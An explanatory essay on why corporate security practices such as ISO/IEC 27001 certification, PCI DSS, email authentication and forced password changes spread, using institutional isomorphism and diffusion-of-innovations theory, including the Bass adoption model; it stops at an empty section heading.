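# How corporate security practices spread: institutional isomorphism and diffusion of innovations

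## What the two theories set out to explain

Institutional isomorphism and diffusion of innovations are sociological theories about why organizations end up doing the same things. Institutional isomorphism grew out of research on schools, publishers and museums, and diffusion of innovations grew out of research on farmers. Since the early 2000s, researchers have applied both to corporate security, meaning the passwords, audits, policies and certificates that companies use to try to keep intruders out and to show others that they are making an effort to do so.

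The two theories address a puzzle that is visible on company websites. A regional bank, a hospital group and a maker of scheduling software have different things to lose and face different attackers, but their security policies tend to cover the same topics (access control, encryption, staff training, incident response, suppliers), and their websites tend to display the same certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, an international security standard, covering 179,877 sites. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Cybersecurity Disclosure Overview* examines the annual reports of companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US firms. Sixty percent of the surveyed companies name at least one outside security framework, though the rule that makes them write about security does not require this. Fifty-one name the Cybersecurity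 Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency.

The likeness lies more in the headings, frameworks and certificates than in the sentences. *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026) analysed the text of 3,440 such filings and found that they vary a good deal in length and specificity. The stock phrases that readers complain about are often a company's own. *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?* (Adams and Moore, 2025) describes generic text that a firm repeats every year because its managers and lawyers have already cleared it. Still, firms with very different risks have settled on much the same list of practices, and the two theories try to explain why.

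### Terms and running examples

A practice is any repeated way of doing something that an organization can adopt or drop. A security norm is a security practice that others in the field expect a company to follow, whether or not a law requires it. An organizational field consists of the organizations that together make up a recognized area of activity. In banking, the field includes the banks, their software suppliers, their large customers, their regulators and the professional bodies that train their staff. Legitimacy is the general perception that an organization acts as an organization of its kind should. A bank with excellent defenses but no written security policy may be safe and still seem to its regulator, insurer and corporate customers to fall short of what they expect of a bank.

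Much of the evidence depends on the difference between adoption and implementation. An organization adopts a practice when it formally takes it up, for example when the board approves a policy or an auditor signs a certificate. Implementation is what happens afterwards in people's daily work. Adoption is substantive if daily work changes and symbolic if little changes beyond the paperwork. Sociologists call the gap between adoption and implementation decoupling. Outsiders mostly see adoption. A US company can report that it follows NIST's framework without saying more, because its annual filing does not require further detail. PwC's *Unpacking the first wave of Form 10-K cyber disclosures* notes that companies need not explain whether they have fully implemented a standard or whether the practices work.

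Four practices serve as running examples.

The standard ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for information security management systems (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2009). These are the procedures an organization uses to identify its risks, choose safeguards and review them. An outside auditor examines the procedures and issues a certificate, which the organization can show to customers.

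The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a list of requirements that Visa, Mastercard and other large card companies impose on businesses that handle card numbers. No government wrote it. A shop accepts the standard in its contract with the bank that processes its card payments, and risks fines or losing the ability to take cards if it doesn't comply.

Email sender authentication protocols (SPF, DKIM and DMARC) let a receiving mail server check whether a message carrying a company's name came from that company. The company turns them on by publishing short records that anyone on the internet can look up.

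Forced password change rules make staff choose a new password at fixed intervals, often every 90 days. Auditors had looked for these rules for many years before NIST advised against them in 2017, so this example is mostly about how a practice ends.

### Where the theories came from

The older line of thought starts with Max Weber, a German sociologist who wrote about the spread of bureaucracy in the early twentieth century. Powell (2023), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture on the history of the theory, summarizes Weber's view that modern life was becoming more calculable and methodical, and that organizations with written rules, specialized tasks and a hierarchy were spreading into every part of it. The English translation of Weber called this condition the iron cage. Weber thought the modern state and the market economy were the main causes of this spread. In this view, organizations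 grew alike because bureaucracy worked, and because competitors and governments punished those without it.

By the 1970s, research had cast some doubt on the claim that bureaucracy worked. Studies of organizations kept finding that staff broke the rules, decisions were not carried out and inspection was too vague to coordinate anything. This left open why organizations had so many departments, programs and written policies if these were not running the work. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organizations adopt them to be legitimate. Laws, courts, professions and public opinion define what a responsible organization has, which gives organizations ready-made parts to adopt. For example, personnel departments appear after psychologists develop a theory of how to select employees, and companies set up environmental programs after pollution becomes a public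 issue with its own experts and laws. Meyer and Rowan wrote that having the right parts "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence", which could also describe many security policies.

Meyer and Rowan called these shared ideas "myths", meaning beliefs, true or false, about the proper way to do something that people take for granted, whatever their effect on the work of a particular organization. Where following a myth would get in the way of the work, they expected organizations to keep the structure for show and carry on as before, relying on everyone's good faith. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), reviewing four decades of this research in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, infer that organizations that separate structure from practice in this way, or "decouple", will avoid close inspection or try to control it. But companies also have an honest reason to keep inspectors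 away from their security defenses, so secrecy alone is poor evidence that the defenses are for show.

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, two young professors at Yale, turned the idea into a theory of whole fields. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) describes how Powell, looking out his office window in 1979, saw management students in jeans and loud colors run into the bathrooms before interviews with consulting firms and come out in white shirts and navy jackets. Both men had already seen the same pattern in their research. DiMaggio had studied New England performance venues that once mixed minstrel shows with Shakespeare and later separated them into popular and elite programs. Powell had watched family publishing houses settle into a few standard types as corporations bought them. Their 1983 article took its title from Weber's phrase "iron cage" and borrowed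 the word isomorphism, meaning sameness of form, from mathematics. They argued that organizations in a field become alike under pressure from the state and others they depend on, from peers they copy when unsure what works, and from the professions that train their staff, a source of pressure they added to Weber's account.

Diffusion research began with a study of hybrid seed corn in two Iowa farming communities, published in 1943 by the rural sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross. They asked farmers when they had first heard of the new seed, when they had first planted it and who or what had persuaded them. Hybrid corn gave better yields, but farmers who adopted it had to buy new seed every year instead of saving some from the last harvest. Everett Rogers later found that people studying new medicines, teaching methods and farm tools had been asking much the same questions without reading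 one another's work. His *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) combined their work into a general account of how a new practice spreads through a population, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so that total adoption over time follows an S-shaped curve.

The two theories began from nearly opposite questions. Ryan and Gross asked why sensible people took years to adopt a practice that clearly benefited them, while Meyer and Rowan asked why practices with no established benefit were so widespread. A security practice can be of either kind, and the people adopting it often cannot tell which.

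The theories also describe different things. Diffusion is the process by which a practice spreads from some organizations to others, and isomorphism, in which organizations come to resemble one another, is a possible result. A single practice can reach every company in an industry while the companies still differ in most other respects. Boxenbaum and Jonsson complain that many researchers wrongly treated isomorphism as the cause of diffusion.

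Researchers were late to apply institutional theory to security. In a 2004 conference paper, Fredrik Björck proposed that it could explain why formal security structures and actual behavior differ. Hou, Gao and Heeks (*The Influence of Institutional Forces on Employee Compliance with Information Security Policies*, 2011) call this the first information security study to use the theory, and could find only one other. They say that Björck thought isomorphism could explain why security policies become "paper tigers", but that he offered no evidence. Later, Uwizeyemungu and Poba-Nzaou used the theory to study the spread of standards such as ISO's (*Understanding Information Technology Security Standards Diffusion*), and Göransson Ording, Gao and Chen used it to study how organizations write security policies (*The influence of inputs in the information security policy development*, 2022).

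### The rival explanations

Similar practices across companies are not by themselves evidence for either theory, because there are at least three more ordinary explanations, each of which is sometimes correct.

One explanation for why a security practice spreads is that it pays for itself. Companies want to avoid losses, and competent managers independently find safeguards that prevent them at a reasonable price. Powell accepts that something like this happens. In his summary of institutional isomorphism, fierce competition is enough to make organizations alike, and institutional pressures matter where competition is weaker. If profitability were the full explanation, the companies with the most to lose should adopt a practice first, and companies should drop it once it stops being worth the money. But a practice can pay for itself in two ways. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate might prevent breaches,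 or it might win contracts from customers who require one. Boxenbaum and Jonsson count a customer's demand for ISO certification as institutional pressure, although for the supplier it is also an ordinary business reason to get certified. Evidence that certificates are profitable therefore does little to separate the explanations unless it also shows where the profit comes from.

Another explanation is that all companies face the same attackers. Weber gave the example of people in the street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain, without imitating one another. Similarly, a wave of forged invoices that hits thousands of firms in one spring could lead them all to adopt email authentication by the summer. In that case, adoption should depend on exposure to the attack, not on whom a company knows or admires. Attackers may also account for some of the vague prose in company filings.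 Haapamäki and Sihvonen point out that a detailed description of a firm's defenses is useful to attackers, so saying little can be a reasonable security decision.

The law may also have changed. In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring companies that sell shares to the public to describe in every annual report how they handle security risks. The new section appeared in thousands of reports within about a year, and the rule is enough to explain this without a theory of imitation. Some industry groups objected at the time that companies would base their security policies on the items in the rule rather than on their own needs.

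The legal explanation overlaps with institutional isomorphism, since DiMaggio and Powell count the state among their pressures. The explanations differ in how far they expect a law's effect to reach. If companies adopt a practice only because they fear the penalty, adoption should stop where the law's coverage ends, and companies should do what the text requires and little else. If the law also changes people's idea of what a proper company does, companies it doesn't cover should start to follow too. Standards make the limit of the law's coverage less clear. BSI's *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards* (2024) notes that laws, regulations and commercial contracts in many countries now refer to ISO/IEC 27001, sometimes as a requirement and sometimes only as a strong recommendation.

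### What each kind of evidence can add

Surveys of security managers are the most common test, and they address motive. Researchers ask how much pressure managers feel from regulators, customers or competitors, and whether their company has adopted a practice or intends to. The same person usually answers both questions, and a manager who believes in a practice may overestimate the support for it. Björck's account of institutions suggests the deeper problem that managers cannot report influences they do not notice. In a passage reproduced in TheorizeIt's *Institutional theory*, he wrote that once a pattern of behavior is taken for granted, people may find it hard to realize that it partly controls what they do.

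Case studies are well suited to finding decoupling, because a researcher who spends months inside one organization can compare its written policy with what staff do. Histories of the security profession trace a practice back over decades to the people who first recommended it. Neither case studies nor histories can show how common a pattern is.

Internet measurements can track the adoption of some security practices without relying on self-reports. Email authentication records are public, so a program can look up millions of domains every month and date each adoption to within a few weeks. This gives the full adoption curve for a whole population, which diffusion researchers since Ryan and Gross have wanted but have mostly had to reconstruct from people's memories. The method works only for practices that are visible from outside, which excludes forced password changes, and a public record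 doesn't show why someone published it.

Company records such as annual reports, breach notices and certificates cover many years, so researchers can compare them with the dates of laws and attacks. However, they record what companies declared, which may not match what they implemented. Even simple counts can mislead. The consultancy Mesopartner explains that the annual ISO survey depends on which certification bodies take part each year, and that some used to report the number of certificates when ISO had asked for the number of sites. In the 2024 figures, a certificate covers nearly two sites on average, so a change in what is counted could look like rapid growth.

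Field experiments deal with the rival explanations most directly. Researchers send a message, such as a comparison of an organization's security with that of its peers, to a random subset of a large group of organizations. Both groups face the same attackers, laws and costs, so if the organizations that got the message improve more, the message is very probably the reason. But a message is a much weaker influence than those the theories describe, and an experiment lasting a few months can't reproduce ten years of customers asking for a certificate or a generation of security managers who all sat the same exams.

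## Institutional isomorphism: why organizations grow alike

Managers usually change their organizations in the hope of improving them, and the changes often make those organizations more like others. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields*, the reprint of their 1983 article, call this a paradox: "rational actors make their organizations increasingly similar as they try to change them". For example, a security manager who replaces improvised rules with a recognized framework changes the company a great deal, but also makes it more like every other company that uses the framework.

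Their explanation begins with how a group of organizations becomes a field, because before then its members have little to conform to.

### How a field forms

Being in the same business is not enough. DiMaggio and Powell list four signs that a field is forming, and card payments show all of them:

- The organizations deal with one another more often. A shop that takes cards deals with a bank, a payment processor, a software supplier and sometimes a security assessor.
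- Some organizations come to dominate, and alliances take shape. The large card companies agreed on one security standard, PCI DSS, and shops have to accept it.
- Each organization has more information to keep up with, such as revised requirements and warnings about new kinds of theft.
- People in these organizations come to see themselves as part of a common enterprise. A shop owner who reads that thieves took card numbers from another chain worries about their own tills.

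Two organizations can belong to the same field without any contact. Two regional banks at opposite ends of a country may have no dealings with each other, but they answer to the same regulator, buy from the same software firms and hire from the same pool of people. DiMaggio and Powell call this structural equivalence: the two have the same kinds of ties to the same third parties. They distinguish it from connectedness, which means that organizations have ties to each other. Structural equivalence makes the theory harder to test, because a lack of contact between two similar companies is not evidence against it.

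Most researchers don't examine where a field begins and ends. Boxenbaum and Jonsson point out that studies usually treat an industry as the field, and that nobody knows how much harm this does. Marquis, Glynn and Davis, who looked at other boundaries, found that companies' charitable and social activities resembled those of other companies in the same local community more than those of their industry. Treating an industry as the field looks risky in corporate security, because the same auditors, consultants and software suppliers serve banks, hospitals and shops.

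### Competition and legitimacy

DiMaggio and Powell distinguish two ways organizations become alike. In competitive isomorphism, a practice spreads because it makes organizations more efficient, and rivals have to copy it or lose business. In institutional isomorphism, a practice spreads because it makes organizations acceptable to the people whose support they need. Heugens and Lander (2007), in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, explain why institutional isomorphism calls for the idea of a field. A researcher can study competition by looking only at the firms in an industry, but the people who judge whether a company is acceptable include regulators, customers and professional bodies.

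DiMaggio and Powell argue that organizations can keep conforming without any evidence that it makes them work better. Conforming can still help, but they expect the reason will often be that others reward organizations for being similar. They do not think conforming organizations are necessarily more efficient than others. They also expected the motive to change over time, because beyond some threshold, adopting an innovation brings legitimacy instead of better performance. Other researchers developed this idea into a two-stage account of adoption.

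### The three pressures

Coercive pressure comes from organizations on which a company depends and from the expectations of the wider society. In security, PCI DSS is a clear example of pressure from dependence. The card companies control access to a payment system that most shops need, so shops accept the standard whether or not they agree with it. A market stall that takes only cash doesn't face this pressure. Heugens and Lander note that researchers measure coercion either as dependence on others' resources or as the effect of laws. Neither measure captures society's expectations, except where lawmakers have written them into law.

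Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. A company that had no break-ins last year cannot easily tell whether its defenses worked or whether nobody tried hard to get in. Its managers may well look for a company that seems to know what it's doing and copy it. For example, a mid-sized manufacturer with no security staff might hire consultants, who compare it with larger firms and recommend the NIST framework because those firms use it. DiMaggio and Powell thought copying could also happen unintentionally, as when an employee changes jobs and brings along the previous employer's practices.

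Heugens and Lander, drawing on work by Haunschild and Miner, distinguish three ways a company may choose what to copy. It may copy what large or successful organizations do (trait-based imitation), what many organizations do (frequency-based imitation) or what seems to have worked well for others (outcome-based imitation). According to Boxenbaum and Jonsson, Still and Strang found that an elite bank comparing itself with other firms copied highly prestigious firms and firms from which it had recruited executives. This suggests that a company's view of which firms are worth copying depends partly on where its executives used to work.

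Normative pressure comes from the professions. DiMaggio and Powell saw a profession as the members of an occupation struggling together to define how they do their work and who may do it. Its standards reach organizations through formal education and networks such as professional associations. Hiring reinforces them because companies recruit from others in their industry and from a narrow range of training institutions. For example, an auditor who has learned that companies should force password changes every 90 days asks for this at every client, and a security manager who learned the same thing agrees. The rule can spread this way without a regulator ordering it or companies copying their rivals.

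The pressures are easier to separate in theory than in practice. In their textbook chapter *How Are Organizations Shaped by Broader Social-Political-Cultural Processes*, Scott and Davis pair each one with a different reason for complying. People comply with coercion to gain rewards or avoid penalties, with norms because they feel obliged, and with shared beliefs because they take them for granted. Scott and Davis list certification as an indicator of normative influence, but Boxenbaum and Jonsson use a customer's demand for ISO certification as an example of coercion. Both classifications are reasonable, since an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can satisfy a customer's contract and a profession's idea of good practice at once. DiMaggio and Powell conceded that the types overlap, and Mizruchi and Fein later argued that researchers' measures of one pressure often fit another just as well.

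Still, the reasons for complying matter if the pressure lifts. Scott and Davis regard rules as the most superficial element and the easiest to change, and shared beliefs as the hardest. If the card companies dropped a requirement, a shop that had complied only because of its contract would probably stop. A company that had never thought of doing things any other way might carry on for years.

### The twelve hypotheses

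DiMaggio and Powell drew twelve predictions from the argument. Six are about which organizations will become most like others, and six about which fields will become most alike or do so fastest.

| | An organization becomes more like others when | A field becomes more alike, or does so faster, when |
|---|---|---|
| **Dependence** | it depends more on another organization, which it then comes to resemble; it gets its resources from fewer sources, which it then comes to resemble | its members rely on one source, or a few similar ones, for vital resources; its members deal more with the state |
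| **Uncertainty** | it is less clear which means lead to which ends, so that it copies organizations it sees as successful; its goals are more ambiguous, with the same result | there are fewer visible models to choose from; its technologies are more uncertain or its goals more ambiguous |
| **Professionalization** | it relies more on academic credentials in choosing managers and staff; its managers take a larger part in trade and professional associations | it is more professionalized; the four signs of a field are further advanced |

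DiMaggio and Powell expected an organization that depends on another to come to resemble it in "structure, climate, and behavioral focus". If they are right, a software company that sells most of its output to one bank should do more than meet the bank's security requirements. It should start to look like a small bank, with committees and sign-offs that no contract mentions. A study that counts certificates among suppliers tests only a weak version of this prediction.

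The predictions about uncertainty seem like they should hold in security. Few managers can say how much a given safeguard reduces the chance of a break-in, "being secure" is an ambiguous goal, and there are only a few well-known frameworks to choose from. But the prediction that companies copy organizations they see as successful fits less well, because success at security is mostly invisible. A manager may go by size or general reputation instead, and a large company with a good reputation may have poor defenses.

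All twelve predictions take the form "the more of this, the more of that", so researchers can test them only by comparing organizations or fields that differ in the supposed cause. Finding that every hospital in a country has a written security policy doesn't test any of them. The predictions about fields are harder to test because they require similar data from many fields, and a study of one industry provides only one data point.

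### Decoupling

Boxenbaum and Jonsson read Meyer and Rowan as describing two ways that conforming can interfere with an organization's work. The accepted practice may be inefficient for that organization, or several accepted practices may contradict one another. For example, a hospital's regulator may want every nurse to log in under their own name, while good care on a busy ward requires opening a patient's record in seconds. The hospital can adopt a policy against shared logins while nurses on the ward keep using one.

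Meyer and Rowan thought that this kind of decoupling could be sensible, because the hospital keeps the support of outsiders while its staff work in the way the job seems to demand. This works only while outsiders take the hospital's policy on trust, so Boxenbaum and Jonsson inferred that organizations that decouple will avoid inspection or try to control it. They may be able to control it just by limiting what the inspector sees. For example, a company that wants an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate chooses and pays the auditing firm and decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover. It can hold a valid certificate for one data center while nobody examines the rest. An honest company may also start with one site, so a narrow certificate is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove decoupling.

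Researchers have found decoupling in different settings. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe Brunsson and Olsen's study of Swedish Rail, where managers feared that a radical reform would cause near chaos. They were surprised to find that the trains and the supervisors running them carried on almost as before. The operating departments were happy to cooperate with the reform because it had so little effect on operations.

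Case studies like these prove that decoupling happens, and the studies that Boxenbaum and Jonsson review are fairly consistent about when. Organizations decouple more under strong coercive pressure, and more still if they distrust whoever is applying it. Westphal and Zajac found that companies that were late to adopt long-term pay plans for their chief executives were less likely than early adopters to put the plans into effect. In another study, they found more decoupling where top executives had power over their boards or had ties to companies that had decoupled before. Decoupling is less common where someone who cares about the practice can check whether it is being followed. In a survey of 302 senior financial executives, those who felt strong pressure from customers, suppliers or shareholders were less likely to ignore their company's ethics code when making strategic decisions.

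If the same holds for security, a customer that sends its own testers will get more from the effort than one that asks for a certificate. The gap between structure and practice may also close by itself. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite Edelman's finding that employment equity laws led organizations to change their structures first and their practices later, even though the organizations had considerable influence over what counted as compliance.

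A practice can also be empty when an organization follows it. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that organizations often carry out their policies faithfully, and at some expense, without any clear link between the policy and its goal. They called this means-ends decoupling. Forced password changes are a likely example. Staff choose a new password every 90 days, so the adoption is substantive by the usual test. But people who know they will soon have to change a password again tend to pick a weak one or just raise the number at the end of the old one.

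Means-ends decoupling undercuts the prediction about inspection. A company that carries out a pointless rule has nothing to hide from its auditor and will pass. More inspection could make matters worse by pushing companies towards practices that an auditor can count. To judge whether a company is secure, an outsider has to know whether its staff follow the policy and whether following it does any good, but audits usually cover only the first.

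### Do fields really grow alike?

Surprisingly few studies of institutional isomorphism measure whether organizations become more alike. Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that most studies assume they do and test whether one of the three pressures is associated with the spread of a practice. Such tests are useful, but they don't show that a field is becoming more uniform, because its members could adopt the same practices while diverging in other ways.

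The theory is also vague about what should become alike. DiMaggio and Powell describe variance lessening "around some central dimension" without naming the dimension, and researchers' results depend heavily on which one they pick. Meyer, Scott and Strang found that American schools were more alike at higher levels of administration than at lower levels, nearer the classroom. Levitt and Nass found that college textbooks were more uniform in physics than in sociology. A researcher who finds no likeness in one respect can always look for it in another, and Boxenbaum and Jonsson conclude that the theory needs more work before anyone could prove it wrong.

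Defenders of the theory can reply that it suggests organizations should be most alike in the parts that outsiders see and judge, and least alike in the parts where the work gets done. The schools fit this pattern, and so do companies that have the same security frameworks and certificates but describe their defenses in different words. This reply is fair if researchers choose which dimension of similarity to compare before they collect the data.

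Kraatz and Zajac (1996) studied American liberal arts colleges in a maturing field, where the theory of institutional isomorphism predicts increasing likeness, and found that the colleges' programs became less alike. Boxenbaum and Jonsson attribute this to growing competition, which pushed colleges to set their programs apart. DiMaggio and Powell did leave room for competition to matter, and colleges may have become more alike in other respects, such as their administration. But the theory should apply well to college programs, which are visible to everyone and central to a college's identity, and colleges are full of professionals with academic credentials. If the theory fails there, it needs a clearer account of when competition outweighs the pressures toward likeness.

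Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge (2009) showed that two reasonable measures of isomorphism can give different results for the same organizations. They measured compliance, or whether organizations moved in the direction of the pressure on them, and convergence, or whether organizations became more alike. In the UK public bodies they studied, compliance was high and convergence much lower. Suppose three councils score 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale of how closely they follow a new standard, and a few years later they score 3, 6 and 9. All three have moved toward the standard, but the differences between them have not changed.

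In security, a regulator who wants every company to improve may be satisfied with compliance. But someone who worries that a whole industry will share the same blind spot needs to know whether companies are converging, and rising adoption of a standard is weak evidence of that.

Others objected that the early theory treated organizations as passive. Scott and Davis, looking back, call it "overly deterministic". Christine Oliver argued in 1991 that organizations have five possible responses to institutional pressure, and conforming is only one of them. Applied to a security standard, they might look like this:

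- Acquiescence: the company adopts the standard as written.
- Compromise: it meets the requirements in part, or bargains over them.
- Avoidance: it arranges its affairs so that the standard hardly applies, for example by having an outside firm handle all its card payments.
- Defiance: it refuses.
- Manipulation: it tries to change the standard, perhaps by getting a seat on the committee that writes it.

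The hypotheses about dependence already explain some of this variety. A retailer that brings in a large share of a card company's business has bargaining power that a corner shop lacks. Other explanations rest on the structure of the field. Greve found that radio stations copied other stations' competitive strategies, as the theory describes, but mostly within their own geographic markets. This produced groups of similar stations in an industry that remained varied as a whole.

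Professions can also slow the spread of a practice. Jonsson found that mutual fund companies with a strong group of financial analysts were much slower to offer index funds, which track the market and so reduce the need for an analyst's judgment. This suggests that the security profession may be the last to give up a rule it has taught for decades. Briscoe and Safford found that controversial practices took off after a company known for opposing them gave in, so the example that matters for such practices may not be that of a leading company.

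### How strong the pressures are

Heugens and Lander estimated how strong the pressures are through a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies. *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)* (2009), the published article, concludes that social structure has a "weak" influence on what organizations do. Their 2007 working paper, an earlier version of the analysis, reports estimates based on 234 effect sizes from 51 studies. Each effect size is a correlation, which ranges from −1 (the two things move in exactly opposite directions) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (they move together perfectly).

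| Relationship in the 2007 version | Effect sizes | Average correlation | Positive in nearly all settings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive pressure and isomorphism | 56 | 0.07 | No |
| Mimetic pressure and isomorphism | 89 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Normative pressure and isomorphism | 39 | 0.10 | No |
| Isomorphism and performance | 50 | 0.23 | No |

These effects are small. If half of the companies in an industry faced strong pressure and half of all the companies adopted some practice, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that 55 percent of the companies under strong pressure adopted it, compared with 45 percent of the rest. Heugens and Lander describe the support for mimetic pressure as the strongest, although its average effect falls between the other two. Its effect is more consistent. For coercive and normative pressure, the likely range of true effects includes zero, so in some settings there may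 be no effect.

DiMaggio and Powell expected organizations to copy those they see as successful, but Heugens and Lander found a weaker link with imitation of prominent or successful organizations than with imitation of common practices. Copying the majority is also harder to distinguish from ordinary reasons for adopting a practice. If a new attack or law drives companies to adopt a safeguard, the number of companies that already have it will predict who adopts next, even if nobody is copying anyone.

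The averages may be too high. Later studies reported larger effects than earlier ones, and Heugens and Lander suspect that results against the theory became harder to publish as it became established. Studies of organizations at a single point in time also reported larger effects than studies that followed them over the years. This matters for corporate security, where the most common test is a survey of managers, usually done once. The pressures were weaker for private organizations than for public ones, and weaker in the United States than elsewhere.

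There is also good reason to think these estimates are too low, because a pressure that acts equally on every organization in a field cannot explain differences among them. If a law binds every bank and every bank obeys, the correlation between legal pressure and adoption within banking is zero, even though the law caused all of the adoption. Most of the pressures in the theory are supposed to act on whole fields, so studies that compare organizations within one field will tend to miss part of their effect. Following a field before and after a pressure arrives, or comparing it with a field the pressure didn't reach, would give a better estimate.

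The largest number in the table concerns the benefits of conforming. In the 2007 version, Heugens and Lander found that these were mostly symbolic, such as a better reputation, with mixed evidence for substantive ones such as lower costs or a higher share price. In the 2009 article, they concluded that conforming improves both. But companies that are already doing well can more easily pay for consultants, certificates and specialist staff, so some of the correlation may come from success leading to conformity.

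## Diffusion of innovations: what an adoption curve shows

Institutional isomorphism describes the pressures on a company to adopt a practice but gives little indication of when the company will do so. Diffusion researchers find out when each member of a population adopted something, plot the running total, and try to work out from the curve why it spread. However, many causes can produce the same curve, and two of the field's best-known findings weakened when later researchers tested other explanations.

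### What makes a practice spread quickly

Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (5th ed., 2003; first published 1962) lists the five attributes that best explained, in past research, why some innovations spread faster than others. How fast an innovation spreads depends on how it looks to the people deciding whether to adopt it, even if they are mistaken.

| Attribute | What a possible adopter wants to know | Email authentication as an example |
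|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Is it better than what we do now? | It stops some forged messages, but much of the benefit goes to the people who would have received them |
| Compatibility | Does it fit our values, experience and needs? | It works with existing mail systems, but can block genuine mail that another firm sends for the company |
| Complexity | Is it hard to understand and use? | The record is short, but someone has to track down every service that sends mail in the company's name |
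| Trialability | Can we try it on a small scale? | A company can collect reports for a while before it asks other servers to reject anything |
| Observability | Can others see the results? | Anyone can look up the record, but few people see the forgeries it stops |

Rogers gives the most weight to relative advantage and compatibility. Trialability also mattered for hybrid corn, since every farmer in Ryan and Gross's study planted the new seed on part of his land before relying on it. Rogers points to solar water heaters in California as evidence for observability, because three or four houses on one block often had them and many other blocks had none. He takes this as a sign that neighbors influence one another, but the pattern could also arise because houses on the same block get similar sunshine and the same salesman may visit them.

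Rogers sorts adopters by how early they act. He calls the first 2.5 percent innovators, the next 13.5 percent early adopters, the next 34 percent the early majority, the next 34 percent the late majority and the last 16 percent laggards. In an industry of 20 companies, that makes about three innovators and early adopters combined, seven companies in each majority and three laggards. The cut-offs are a convention that divides a bell curve of adoption dates at its average and at one or two standard deviations from it, so every practice that reaches a whole population has laggards by definition.

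According to Rogers, innovators look for new ideas and have contacts far outside their own community, but their neighbors often find them odd and don't follow them. People are more likely to follow opinion leaders, who stay closer to local norms. Rogers says adoption typically takes off once about 10 to 20 percent of people have adopted the innovation, when others start hearing about it from people like themselves. If companies behave similarly, a startup famous for its security might persuade fewer banks than an ordinary bank would.

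### Why prevention spreads slowly

Most security practices are preventive, meaning that a company pays now to avoid harm later. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, a paper on preventing addiction, Rogers (2002) argued that such practices spread slowly partly because their rewards are delayed. In security, the reward is also hard to recognize because it is a break-in that doesn't happen.

Suppose that companies without a certain safeguard have a 5 percent chance of a serious break-in each year, and that the safeguard halves this chance, which few safeguards are likely to do. Over ten years, about 60 percent of the companies without it would still have no break-in, and about 22 percent of the companies with it would have at least one. If a manager compared one company of each kind, there would be a 31 percent chance that only the company without the safeguard had suffered a break-in and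 a 13 percent chance that only the company with it had. In the remaining 56 percent of cases, both companies or neither would have had one.

Clear results don't guarantee fast adoption, either. In 1601, the English captain James Lancaster gave the sailors on one of his four ships lemon juice every day, and they stayed healthy. By the halfway point of the voyage, 110 of the 278 sailors on the other three ships had died of scurvy. James Lind, a naval physician, ran another successful trial of citrus fruit in 1747, but the British Navy did not adopt citrus until 1795. Rogers explains that other remedies had their own supporters and that Lind was not a prominent figure in naval medicine. Meanwhile, the navy readily adopted new ships and guns.

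Rogers's best-known example of failed diffusion is a campaign to persuade the 200 families of Los Molinas, a village in Peru, to boil their drinking water. After two years, the local health worker had persuaded eleven families. Villagers associated boiled water with illness, so a healthy person who drank it went against custom. One woman who did boil her water thought of herself as sickly, and custom prescribed boiled water for the sick. Another was an outsider who, in Rogers's view, wanted the health worker's approval. A survey that recorded only who boiled water would not have separated these women from people who boiled it for hygiene, just as a count of security certificates mixes companies with different motives.

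### An S-curve from imitation

Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, turned imitation into an equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). He assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase of a new product depends on how many people have already bought it. Applied to companies, the assumption concerns the adoption hazard, which is the chance that a company that has not yet adopted a practice does so in the next period:

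hazard = p + qF

Here F is the share of companies that have adopted. The constant p stands for outside influences, such as advertising or official advice, which stay equally strong throughout. The constant q stands for the influence of earlier adopters, which grows with their number. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.38, a company has a 3 percent chance per year of adopting when no others have, and a 22 percent chance when half of them have.

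The share of companies still able to adopt is 1 − F, so F grows at the rate

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Collecting the terms in F on one side and integrating from the start, when F is zero, gives

(p + qF) / (p(1 − F)) = e^((p+q)t)

and solving for F gives the adoption curve:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Adoption is fastest when (p + qF)(1 − F) is largest, which happens when F = (q − p)/2q, a little below one half. Putting this value into the integrated equation reduces its left side to q/p, so the peak comes at

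t = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

If q is no larger than p, adoption is fastest at the start, and the curve isn't S-shaped.

The values 0.03 and 0.38 are the averages that Sultan, Farley and Lehmann found in 1990 across 213 earlier applications of such models. With these values, an industry of 20 companies would have about 1 adopter after one year, 3 after three years, 9 after six and 16 after ten. Adoption would peak after about 6.2 years, at a little over two companies a year. In total, about 4 of the 20 companies would adopt because of outside influence and 16 because of earlier adopters.

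Bass's model predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well for eleven consumer durables, and a later review, *Diffusion of New Products*, describes the same pattern in many products and countries. But q combines several processes that a manager or regulator would want to distinguish. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) lists four ways that earlier adopters can influence the rest. A company may learn from them, want their approval, or fear that they will gain an edge over it. The practice may also become more useful as more companies adopt it, as telephones did. Email authentication works partly in this last way, because a company's record has no effect unless other companies' mail servers check it.

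### The same curve without imitation

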